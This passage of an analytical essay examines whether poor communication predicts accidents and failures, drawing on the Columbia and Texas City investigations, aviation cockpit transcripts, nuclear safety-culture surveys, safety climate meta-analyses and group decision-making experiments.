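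The engineers knew that they could not tell how bad the damage was, but none of them knew that the wing had a hole in it, so the common account that the engineers knew and the managers would not listen is too simple. Rocha accepted the team's conclusion on 26 January, after talking to two of the analysts. The engineers' uncertainty carried less weight at each step towards the people in charge, much as Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy would predict. The managers also knew a good deal. Austin had told Ham in writing on 22 January that foam could do enough damage to destroy a shuttle, and his list of the most vulnerable places included the panels along the wing's leading edge. Ham therefore had a clear warning about foam in general, but she did not have a clear account of how little the engineers knew about this strike and did not seek one.

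The pictures might not have saved the crew. At the investigators' request, NASA later studied what it could have done. A repair in orbit would have been very risky. A rescue by the shuttle Atlantis looked more promising, since round-the-clock work could have made Atlantis ready by 10 February and Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February. But the rescue would have worked only if everything went smoothly and managers were sure before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight, that the damage was catastrophic. Ham stopped the requests for pictures on 22 January. Hale had received the first request on 17 January but did not call the military until the 22nd. On this timetable, that delay probably reduced the crew's chances of rescue more than the cancellation did.

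### Texas City: warnings that arrived

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists several communication faults on the day, including a poor handover between shifts. It also lists broken instruments, exhausted operators, too few staff and occupied trailers placed too close to the unit. The tower had overfilled before, and there had been several attempts since 1991 to remove the type of vent equipment that released the liquid.

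BP had received the most relevant warnings in writing much earlier. A study in 2002 warned of a major accident at the site. An audit in 2003 found that "the condition of infrastructure and assets is poor", and a 2004 review of BP's audits pointed to "systemic underlying issues". Two other units at the refinery had serious incidents that year. The consulting firm Telos then surveyed the workforce about safety, and one of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited all this in describing BP's response to reports of serious safety problems as "ineffective".

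The warnings reached people who could have acted on them, so this was hardly a communication breakdown. An inspector who asked only whether BP listened to its workers and looked for hazards might have been impressed, because many companies never commission a study, an audit and a survey of the same site within three years. To see the problem, the inspector would have had to check how many of the 2002 findings BP had dealt with by 2004.

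Budget cuts are one explanation for why the problems remained. BP acquired the refinery in its 1998 merger with Amoco, and according to CBS News it soon ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries. More cuts followed in 2005, after the warnings. If the cuts caused both the poor maintenance and the reluctance to hear about it, better reporting would have prevented the explosion only if it had also led BP to change the budget.

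The site's good injury figures made the warnings easier to discount. Investigators criticised BP for concentrating on personal safety, such as preventing falls, rather than process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, directing its inspections towards sites where they were high. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that the investigators concluded this had reduced the regulator's attention to other dangers.

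The refinery's leadership also changed frequently. This could do harm if, for example, a manager commissioned a study and left before it was finished, and the successor inherited a list of expensive repairs and a smaller budget. But the changes were not secret, and turnover alone is not an opaque personnel change. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the safety implications of organisational changes, including the mergers and the reorganisations at the site. BP's internal report on its managers also described "muddled" organisation, according to the trade magazine ISHN, and recommended firing four executives and managers.

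The same internal report concluded that BP had not maintained the refinery properly for some years before 2002. The managers of 2005 had therefore inherited part of the problem, and turnover may have done less to cause the decline than to keep anyone from staying long enough to reverse it. In EHS Today's *CSB Lead Investigator to Panel* (2005), Don Holmstrom, who led the official investigation, also traced the mistakes made on the day of the accident to decisions by site and corporate managers, "sometimes years earlier".

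### Causing problems and failing to correct them

At both Columbia and Texas City, a problem developed over years, and people later had the chance to correct it. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2021), in *Causal and corrective organisational culture*, looked for such patterns in published case studies of institutional failure, including accidents and corruption. They found 74 articles that used culture to explain a failure, coded the cultural factors in each, and identified 23 that recurred.

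They sorted these factors into two groups. *Causal culture* produces the problem, for example through poor priorities or inadequate training. *Corrective culture* determines whether people fix a problem once it exists, for example by listening to employees and acting on what they report. In most cases, somebody had a chance to prevent the failure and did not take it. Managers ignored warnings more often in the case studies of safety failures than in those of ethical failures.

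Distinguishing causal from corrective culture is useful because they call for different remedies. At NASA, the pressure to keep to a launch schedule and the habit of treating foam as a maintenance matter belong to causal culture, while the demand for a "mandatory need" belongs to corrective culture. An organisation can be good at only one of the two. A company that cuts corners but fixes whatever its staff complain about may well be safer than a careful company that never reopens a decision. *Problems in dealing with problems* (Hald, Gillespie and Reader, 2025) later developed corrective culture into a separate model, on the grounds that researchers had said much more about how culture causes problems than about how it stops people from correcting them.

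The numbers are weaker evidence than the distinction. The review counts how often researchers gave a certain explanation for a failure, not how often that explanation was correct. It included only articles about the relationship between culture and failure, so it could not have shown that culture usually has little to do with failure. And because all 74 articles are about failures, they cannot show how often successful organisations ignore their employees.

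### What pilots said before 172 crashes

Cockpit voice recorders capture what people said before anyone knew how the flight would end, so they avoid one weakness of interviews and case studies. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, found 372 transcripts in three online databases. After they excluded duplicates, transcripts they couldn't retrieve and those not in English, 172 accidents from 1962 to 2018 remained, in which 11,001 people died. Their main analysis used 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers.

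Research assistants marked each turn in which someone raised a possible danger or expressed concern. They then recorded whether, in the next three turns, the others ignored the concern, disagreed with it, acknowledged it or acted on it at once. The researchers compared two coders' judgements on 291 turns from two transcripts and found an agreement score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The researchers called this good, but it allows for a fair amount of disagreement, and two transcripts are a small sample.

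Crew members spoke up in all but two of the accidents, which contradicts the popular story that planes crash because a timid first officer says nothing. On average, about 14% of their speaking turns raised a danger. Excluding very short transcripts and flights where nobody spoke up, the share ranged from 1% to 67%. Deference did matter somewhat, as junior crew spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept inequalities of power.

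The result is less surprising given how broadly the researchers defined speaking up. They included a co-pilot who remarked on a "lot of birds" too late for the crew to avoid them. In another case, a plane had run out of fuel, the first officer said they could not reach any airport, and the captain told him to declare an emergency. The researchers counted this as a concern followed by immediate action. Nearly everyone will speak up in this sense when the engines are failing. It is more useful to know whether anyone spoke up while there was still time, but the count of accidents with at least one concern does not show this, or how many concerns people kept to themselves.

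Noort and colleagues conclude that safety training should focus more on listening. Some of their cases support this strongly. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the plane was flying too slowly, but the rest of the crew were busy looking for a light near the runway and ignored him. In 33 accidents, the crew responded poorly to concerns more than once. Crews raised fewer concerns where responses were poor, though the quality of the responses explained only about 4% of the variation.

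But in 82 accidents, every response to a concern was good and the plane still crashed. In a similar accident, which may have been one of the 82, the first officer repeatedly reported engine trouble and the crew recognised the problem, but ice had already damaged the engines and they could not fix it. Listening to a concern helps only if the crew can still act on it, and in the last minutes before a crash they often can't.

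Since the early 1980s, airlines have trained crews to communicate better, in programmes known as crew resource management. In the accident transcripts, crews spoke up less after this training was introduced, although their colleagues responded better when they did. Noort and colleagues suggest that better listening made it unnecessary to repeat a warning, or that the training prevented some accidents altogether. If it did prevent accidents, the flights on which speaking up worked best would be missing from the transcripts, so studying accidents alone could make a successful programme look like a failure.

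### The claim about hospital errors

In medicine, speakers and training companies often say that communication failures cause most serious errors, usually putting the share between 60% and 80%. The figure generally comes from the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals. The Commission collects reports on *sentinel events*, in which a patient unexpectedly dies or suffers serious harm. The hospital reviews each event and lists its root causes, and communication has long been among the most common.

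The figure is the share of reported events in which the hospital's own reviewers named communication as a cause. Reviewers can name several causes for one event, so the same death may count towards communication, leadership and staffing, and the percentages for all causes add up to far more than 100. The figure therefore does not show that better communication alone would prevent 70% of the deaths. The category is also broad, covering problems as different as a nurse afraid to question a surgeon, a misread prescription and a test result that nobody passed on. Most reporting is voluntary, and the Joint Commission cautions that the reports cover only a small proportion of events and cannot show how often each kind occurs.

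Even a perfect count of accidents involving communication failure would not show how often communication fails without harming anyone. Suppose staff on a group of wards leave out something important in 2,000 handovers a month, and one of these omissions leads to the month's only death. Communication failure contributed to 100% of the deaths, but an inspector who found an omission would learn almost nothing about where the next death would occur.

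### Why investigations cannot show prediction

The same problem affects the two big accident reports. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about Columbia because it was destroyed. Nobody examined the e-mails from successful shuttle missions as closely, so we don't know how often managers refused engineers' requests on flights that landed safely. If they refused requests on most missions, the refusals were useless as a warning of an accident.

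The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and foam destroyed one shuttle, Columbia. Foam loss of any kind therefore preceded disaster about one time in 65. Large pieces from the same part of the tank as the one that destroyed Columbia came off on seven known flights, so this narrower sign preceded disaster about one time in seven. With a single disaster, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk, but the contrast suggests that a specific warning sign can predict disaster much better than a very general one, such as "poor communication".

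The investigators nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known foam losses had happened on Columbia's flights, and they considered criticising NASA for failing to notice the pattern. Then they realised that Columbia had carried a suitable camera more often than the other shuttles. They had pictures of the relevant part of the tank for 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but for only 14 of Atlantis's 26. Columbia may therefore have shed foam no more often than the others. Organisations that have had an accident stand out for the same reason, because that is where investigators look for blocked warnings.

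Knowing the outcome also changes how strong a warning seems. In one chapter of their report, the Columbia investigators called foam strikes a "weak" signal, which managers overlooked because they were biased towards strong signals from the engines and boosters. In another, they called the foam loss of October 2002 a "strong signal" that engineers ignored, though they added that this was "in retrospect". Both descriptions may be fair. Ham's team also had to deal with a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and a slightly overweight shuttle. If one of these had caused the accident, an investigator could have found early signs of that too.

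Some warnings were written before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced them. In 1999 an independent team told NASA that information was not flowing properly up from the shop floor or down from supervisors, and that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. The Texas City audits also came before the accident there. These documents are the best evidence in either case that a communication problem was visible in advance. But we know about these organisations because of their accidents, and there may be many refineries with equally alarming audits that never explode.

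Crashes need to be compared with cases that ended well, but Noort and colleagues say they studied only accidents because airlines guard the data from normal flights and close calls. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) analysed 45 transcripts from before crashes and near misses. They argue that crews who engage with a colleague's concern can build a shared and accurate picture of the danger, which may help them avoid a crash. Including near misses makes this a better comparison than crashes alone, and it may help explain why some emergencies end well. But the study leaves out uneventful flights, so it can't show which crews are likely to get into an emergency.

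### What investigations can show

Investigations are much better than staff surveys at establishing the order of events. On the afternoon of 17 January, before anyone had begun to analyse the foam strike, a NASA log entry recorded that managers had little concern and that the work could wait until after the holiday weekend. Ham's team could later say that it had relied on the engineers' analysis, but the log shows that the managers formed their opinion first and then welcomed an analysis that agreed with it.

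Investigations can also show how a warning fails, which rules out some explanations. After the accident, shuttle managers said that engineers with a safety concern had been obliged to raise it. The record shows that the engineers did raise it, three times by different routes, but that under the "mandatory need" rule they then had to prove a danger before they could get the evidence for it. Encouraging the engineers to speak up might have persuaded Rocha to send his e-mail, but it would not have removed the rule. The cockpit recordings likewise show that a plane can crash even when its crew speaks up.

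Finally, knowing the mechanism lets an observer measure something more specific than "bad communication", which is too vague to count. An observer could have measured how long NASA took to answer a request from its engineers, and checked whether the answer reached the people who had asked. At Texas City, an observer could have counted the unrepaired faults from the 2002 study at any time in the three years before the explosion.

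## Survey studies: does poor communication today go with failures next year?

Researchers who survey a whole industry also hear from the places where nothing went wrong, and they can check a year later which places had failures. Surveys are therefore a fairer test of whether poor communication predicts failure than accident investigations are. The best example comes from American nuclear power.

### The American nuclear survey

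In summer 2010, Morrow and colleagues invited 6,333 people, about 100 from each nuclear site, to answer an online questionnaire. They received 2,876 usable replies from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC, and the third worked for the industry's own oversight body, which owned the data.

Staff rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about their site. The researchers sorted 60 of these statements into nine factors: management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, the priority given to safety, and training quality. The communication factor had seven statements, such as "There is good communication about nuclear safety issues that affect my job". The researchers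 call the result safety culture, though it is really safety climate.

The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared them with eleven performance records for 2010 and for 2011. The table below gives the correlations for the communication factor and for the survey as a whole. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that sites where staff gave better answers tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship.

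| Record for each site | Communication, 2010 | Communication, 2011 | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.35* | −0.24 | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.12 | −0.28* | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.31* | −0.18 | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concerned human performance | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.28* | −0.12 |
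| Those findings that concerned identifying and fixing problems | −0.32* | −0.20 | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Unresolved themes running through the findings | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.19 | −0.29* | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.28* | −0.44* | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.39* | −0.23 | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.14 | −0.33* | −0.11 | −0.31* |
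| Staff accident rate | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites where staff rated communication lower tended to have more trouble, but the relationship is modest. A correlation of −0.3 means that 9% of the variation in shutdowns (0.3 squared) is associated with variation in communication scores. If both measures followed a bell curve, a site in the lower half for communication would have about a 60% chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50% for a site picked at random.

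The correlation between communication and unplanned shutdowns fell from −0.35 in 2010 to −0.24 in 2011, so the share of variation it accounted for fell from 12% to 6%. This drop may well be chance, because with only 63 sites, a correlation of −0.24 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.46 to zero. For the same reason, although the 2011 figure is not statistically significant, it doesn't show that the relationship had disappeared.

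Averaged across the eleven records, the correlation with communication was about −0.22 in 2010 and −0.25 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues concluded that same-year correlations tended to be stronger than those with the following year, which is true of shutdowns and human errors but not overall. Poor communication went mainly with shutdowns, errors and inspection findings in 2010, and with lost output, complaints to the NRC and closer oversight in 2011. Only chemical impurities had a significant correlation in both years. A regulator who saw a low communication score in 2010 would have had some reason to expect problems, but little idea of which ones.

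The researchers calculated 220 correlations, counting the overall score, the nine factors, the eleven records and both years. If nothing were related, about 11 would pass the 5% significance threshold by luck. Nearly 100 did, so luck is not a good explanation for the general pattern, even though many of the correlations overlap and are not separate evidence. Luck could more easily explain any single result, such as why communication was related to lost output in 2011 but not in 2010.

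### Why the survey cannot single out communication

A site's communication score correlated at 0.95 with its score on the whole survey. Some of this is automatic, because the total includes the communication questions, but they make up only 7 of the 60. Communication also correlated at 0.89 with both management commitment and decision-making. Staff who rated their site's communication highly apparently rated nearly everything else about the site highly too.

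A test of whether communication matters in its own right would compare sites that are equally well managed but differ in how well people communicate. The survey found hardly any such sites, so the correlation of −0.35 between communication and shutdowns could come from poor communication, poor management, or a general dissatisfaction that affected every answer.

Morrow and colleagues tried to separate the factors with 22 regressions, one for each record in each year. A regression estimates how much each factor predicts when the others stay the same. Communication was not a significant predictor in any of them, and in most of them better communication went with slightly worse performance. This isn't evidence that communication does harm, because when several predictors are nearly identical, a regression divides their shared predictive power almost arbitrarily, and chance variation in the data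 can make a helpful factor look harmful.

The "questioning attitude" factor did best, with a significant relationship to four of the 2010 records even when the other factors were held constant. One of its statements was that staff "promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety", which is closer to the concern about blocked warnings than some of what the survey counted as communication. The result gives some support to the idea that reporting matters, though this factor too had a correlation of 0.85 with communication.

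Together, the nine factors explained 52% of the variation between sites in complaints to the NRC in 2010 and 48% in 2011. These figures are too high, because with 63 sites, nine predictors made of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation on average. After the standard adjustment for this, the factors explained 39% of the variation in complaints in 2011, 15% in chemical impurities and only 6% in shutdowns. Of the eleven records for 2011, the regression as a whole was significant only for complaints and impurities.

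The result for complaints is also the least surprising. Staff who say in a survey that their site ignores problems are likely to tell the regulator the same thing, so the survey and the complaints may reflect the same opinion. The link could still help a regulator predict where complaints will come from, but it is weaker evidence that a site is dangerous than a link with equipment failures would be.

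Studies in other industries have the same difficulty. In a 2009 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the safety climate of a group or organisation and its accidents and injuries. But they counted safety communication as part of a broader category called management commitment. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues kept the parts of climate separate and found that the most robust predictor of injuries was whether staff believed their managers were committed to safety. Survey research cited as evidence that poor communication predicts accidents therefore usually shows a broader link, that staff who distrust management's commitment to safety work in places with somewhat more accidents.

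### Which came first

Much of the research on whether safety climate predicts accidents looked at accidents that had already happened. Researchers would give workers a questionnaire and compare their answers with injuries over the previous year or more. Such a study may show only that people who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their employer. Even so, the usual view is that climate is "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", as *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) puts it, citing several meta-analyses.

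Beus and colleagues separated the two directions and found that, for groups and organisations, earlier injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, while climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. They concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the evidence for a difference is slight because the margins of error overlap almost completely. Influence does seem to run both ways. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found the opposite order, with a correlation of roughly −0.34 where researchers measured climate first and −0.22 where they measured it afterwards. However, Clarke combined studies of individual workers with studies of whole groups, and only six of the studies measured climate first.

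Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries varies widely around the average, from about −0.65 in some settings to 0.18 in others, so in some workplaces a good climate may not go with fewer injuries. Climate predicted injuries less well in studies that counted them over a longer period. Beus and colleagues suggest that new equipment, a merger or a change of managers can alter a workplace after the survey. A questionnaire from two years ago may therefore no longer describe the organisation accurately.

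The wording of the questions matters too. Some climate surveys ask how dangerous the job is, and a roofer can truthfully call the work dangerous while thinking the employer takes every precaution. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more questions that were not about climate were more strongly related to past injuries, but not more strongly to future ones. Such questions can make a survey look more valid than it is, because workers can base their answers on accidents that have already happened.

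Unreported injuries also complicate the evidence. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If people hide injuries most often where the climate is worst, those workplaces will seem safer than they are, and the measured link between climate and injuries will be weaker than the real one.

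Few researchers have followed the same workplaces for long. In 2006 Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin published a study that followed work groups for five years. According to Morrow and colleagues, they found that a group's climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely. Motivation affected behaviour, and behaviour predicted the following year's accidents, but climate did not. Neal and Griffin argued that climate is too remote a cause to predict accidents directly.

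That is plausible, because a correlation gets weaker with each intermediate step. Suppose climate affects accidents only through safe behaviour. If climate had a correlation of 0.5 with safe behaviour, and safe behaviour had a correlation of −0.3 with accidents, then climate would have a correlation of only −0.15 with accidents. A researcher would need about 350 groups to have a good chance of detecting it. But studies would find the same result if climate had no effect on accidents, so this argument can explain why the evidence is missing but doesn't show that climate affects accidents.

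Studies of offshore oil and gas can have too few cases to detect a link. In 2003, Kathryn Mearns and colleagues compared safety climate with accident and incident rates on 13 installations. The relationships were mostly in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant, and they were much weaker in the second year than in the first. With 13 installations, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant, and hardly any study in this field has found one that large. The lack of a significant result is therefore little evidence for or against a link.

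The nuclear survey is more likely than most to have measured opinion before the failures, at least for the 2011 records. Staff answered between mid-June and mid-August 2010, so roughly half of the shutdowns in that calendar year's records had probably happened already. Even the 2011 results don't establish which came first, because a site that had been in trouble since 2008 could have had gloomy staff in 2010 and more trouble in 2011. Nobody has shown that low scores appear before a site's problems begin, only that they come before later problems.

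### How many troubled sites would a survey find?

The nuclear survey covered almost every site, so it can show how often staff complain about communication at sites that go on to do well. Suppose an inspector had visited the 16 sites with the lowest communication scores in 2010, about a quarter of the total. With a correlation of −0.25, roughly the average for the following year, about six of them would be among the worst quarter on a given record in 2011, compared with four if the inspector had picked 16 sites at random. The inspector would still have missed about ten of the 16 worst sites and visited about ten that were outside the worst quarter.

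Using survey results to choose which sites to visit might be worthwhile if the survey is cheap and a visit does no harm, but the results would be a poor basis for declaring a site unsafe. The records cover only less serious problems, and staff accidents had no relationship with communication in 2010.

The comparison also requires many similar sites. The average communication score was 5.78 out of 7, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Morrow and colleagues stress that nobody has established what score separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one. A company that surveyed only its own staff and got 5.78 could not tell whether that score was a cause for concern.

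Such a company might instead repeat the survey and watch for changes. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* surveyed manufacturing workers at the start of a programme to improve safety behaviour and again a year later. Workers' views on the importance of safety training predicted how safely people behaved, but the size of the change in climate scores did not necessarily match the size of the change in behaviour. A company's scores could therefore rise a good deal while its staff behaved about as safely as before.

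A more ambitious study took place at Hanford in Washington State, where a contractor manages 177 underground tanks of nuclear waste. The contractor surveyed its workforce in 2017 and 2020 and received more than 1,500 replies each time. King, Hammond and two colleagues compared the results with 29 performance indicators, from injuries to overdue repairs, and concluded that safety culture and performance were related. King and Hammond (2023) reprint the study in *Interpretive Guide to Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*.

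Their figures do not support this. Only 6% of the correlations with monthly indicators and 2% of those with quarterly indicators were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. They found many significant results in regressions, but for the 2017 survey they had just seven quarters of data and four predictors. One of their regressions fit the data almost perfectly, which can happen with so few points even when the predictors have no real relationship to the outcome.

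In one result, contrary to what one would expect, higher scores in 2020 for leadership and safety communication, which the researchers had combined into a single factor, were associated with more unexpected events such as pipe breaks and power failures. The researchers suggest that visits from senior managers distracted workers, or that trust in managers made people complacent. The result may also be due to chance, since so many comparisons will produce some false associations.

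The Hanford study could not have shown that survey answers predict later events. Workers answered the 2020 survey in January and February 2020, but the performance data used with it run from November 2017 to March 2020, so nearly all the events had already happened. At most, the results show how past performance affects workers' opinions.

### Does a survey add anything to the record?

A survey also has to improve on a forecast made from past performance alone. In *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft report for the NRC, Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992) looked for organisational factors that could serve as leading indicators. They tested how well data on 58 plants from 1985 and 1986 predicted six measures in 1987 and 1988, including shutdowns, failures of safety systems and radiation exposure. The earlier data included past performance, rule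 violations, the owner's profits, spending on the plant and business strategy.

Past performance was the most consistent predictor. Other factors predicted some measures but not others, and the importance of individual factors changed when the researchers repeated the analysis for a later period. They argued that plants get stuck in good or bad cycles because improvement requires someone to recognise the problem, money to fix it, and an attentive owner. They also warned that patterns across all plants cannot predict when a particular plant will get into trouble.

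Nichols and colleagues used public records rather than staff surveys, so their study does not rule out that communication also helps predict failures. After interviewing 89 people at seven sites, they advised the NRC to look at how well plants communicate, but they did not test that advice statistically. They did show that public records are a strong alternative to any new warning sign.

Morrow and colleagues had two years of records for the same sites, but they did not test whether their survey improved on a prediction from past shutdowns alone. The communication score had a correlation of −0.35 with shutdowns in 2010 and −0.24 with shutdowns in 2011. If, for illustration, the two years' shutdowns had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, controlling for the 2010 shutdowns would shrink the score's correlation with 2011 shutdowns to about −0.08, which is less than 1% of the variation. A regulator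 who already had the shutdown record would then gain almost nothing from the survey.

The result would be different for complaints to the NRC, which correlated only weakly with the communication score in 2010 but more strongly in 2011. If complaints also had a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, the communication score would still have a correlation of about −0.26 with 2011 complaints after controlling for 2010 complaints. The survey might therefore improve on predictions from past records for some kinds of problems but not others. The researchers could check this with data they already have.

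Attempts to validate other leading indicators have often failed for lack of data. Ayres, Wreathall and Merritt (2001), in *Predictive Validity of Leading Indicators*, planned to test a set of them at two nuclear plants but could run the statistics at only one. Their results for normal operation were contradictory. They had more success comparing two planned maintenance shutdowns, one that went well and one that went badly. Before the bad one, the plant had larger backlogs of repairs and of unanswered requests for engineering work, and it spent less on training. The backlog of requests is a promising sign of blocked communication because it is easy to count and does not depend on anyone's opinion, but two shutdowns at one plant are too few to show that it predicts problems.

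Cowser's master's thesis, *Leading Indicators of Safety in Nuclear Energy* (2015), also failed to validate any indicators, but this is not evidence against them. Cowser asked people in the industry to rate 18 possible indicators and received six completed replies, all from South Carolina. Cowser did not compare any of the indicators with what later happened at a plant, so even many more replies would have shown only which indicators people in the industry believe in.

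The best evidence that communication problems can help predict failures, beyond what past failures predict, comes from complaints rather than a survey. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (Joe and Blackwood, 2006) studied 64 American nuclear sites from 2001 to 2004. It counted the allegations made to the NRC about each site and the human-performance problems that inspectors or the companies had documented. In all three pairs of consecutive years, sites with more allegations had more human-performance problems the following year, even after the study accounted for the problems those sites already had. More human-performance problems also usually predicted more allegations the following year.

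Joe and Blackwood called the analysis preliminary. They reported a significant improvement in the forecasts but did not give its size. The improvement may also have occurred because inspectors pay more attention to sites that attract complaints, and so write down problems that they would have missed elsewhere. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the analysis with failures that occur whether or not an inspector is looking, such as unplanned shutdowns.

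## Experiments that change how people communicate

The nuclear survey could not show whether communication itself mattered, because staff who rated it poorly also rated nearly everything else poorly. Experiments can isolate the effect of communication. Researchers take similar teams, make communication easier or harder for some of them, and count the errors. If they choose those teams at random, both groups should have a similar mix of strong and weak teams, so a large difference in errors probably comes from the change in communication.

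### Groups that overlook what only one member knows

Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a product or delay it. There are four reasons to launch and seven to delay, all equally weighty. Each manager knows all four reasons to launch but only three to delay, one that they all know and two that the others don't. So each arrives in favour of launching. If they told one another everything, they would know all seven reasons to delay and change their minds.

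Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because no member can see the best option from their own information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used the same numbers to explain why discussion often fails to reveal it. This can happen even when no one is afraid or dishonest, because a fact that several people know has several chances to come up. If each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any reason they know, a reason known to only one manager comes up 30% of the time, while one known to all three comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). On average, the meeting will hear about 2.6 reasons to launch and 2.5 to delay. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further towards launching.

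Stasser and Titus gave 228 students descriptions of three invented candidates for student president and had them choose one in groups of four. The best candidate had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of that candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones. The four members had the full description between them, and the researchers had warned them that others in the group might have information they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

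Discussion did not correct the mistake. In one version of the experiment, the share of students who favoured the wrong candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so they gave some groups information that split their members between the two weaker candidates. Those groups did no better. All seven groups that chose the best candidate despite the missing information happened to include at least two members who had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

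Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If that figure compares odds, as is common when researchers pool yes-or-no results, then on a task that 80% of fully informed groups get right, only about a third of groups with a hidden profile would succeed. The effect is large, but experimenters design these tasks so that the facts everyone knows are misleading. In a real meeting those facts may well support the right decision, and the experiments don't measure how often they do.

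Sharing the facts may not be enough either. BP's managers at Texas City, for example, had their warnings in writing. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, reports two experiments that removed group discussion as an obstacle. In one, people read their own share of the information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged everything. They still hardly ever found the best candidate, apparently because they judged new facts by whether they fitted the preference they already had.

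Sharing information still seems to be necessary, though a group may well dismiss a fact that someone mentions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when each person held unique clues, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. This suggests that replacing most of a team at once could make it worse at pooling what its members know, while replacing one member would not necessarily do so. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing a devil's advocate also improved decisions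 but increased personal friction.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and also found that teams that shared more information performed better. This held for every type of task and measure examined, although many of the studies only observed how much teams shared. Teams shared less when their members differed more, which is when they had the most to gain from sharing. This may contribute to the problem of silos in software teams.

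Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also distinguished between two kinds of sharing, mentioning facts that only one member has and talking openly in general. A survey statement such as "there is good communication" mainly measures open talk. The students in the hidden-profile experiments could have sincerely agreed with it after spending an hour discussing facts they all already knew.

### Rude remarks during a simulated emergency

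In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez and colleagues tested professionals on a task close to their normal work. They recruited 72 people from neonatal intensive care units at four Israeli hospitals and formed 24 teams, each with one doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a rapidly worsening bowel disease. Later in the exercise, a leaking line caused fluid to press on the baby's heart, and the team had to recognise this and drain the fluid.

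The researchers told the teams that a visiting American expert was watching by webcam, but his remarks were recorded. Thirteen teams, chosen at random, heard him criticise Israeli medicine but not their own team. He said that he was not impressed with it and, ten minutes into the exercise, that staff like those he had seen in Israel "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral remarks.

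Three clinicians watched the videos and scored each person from 1 to 5, without knowing which remarks the team had heard. People who heard the rude remarks averaged 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for procedures such as resuscitation, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the others. Those who heard the rude remarks also shared less information and were less ready to ask one another for help.

Rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnostic scores and 11% in procedural scores. In their discussion, Riskin and colleagues mistakenly say it explained 52% and 43%. Those figures come from a model that also includes information-sharing and help-seeking, so they also reflect differences in how well people worked together that had nothing to do with the expert.

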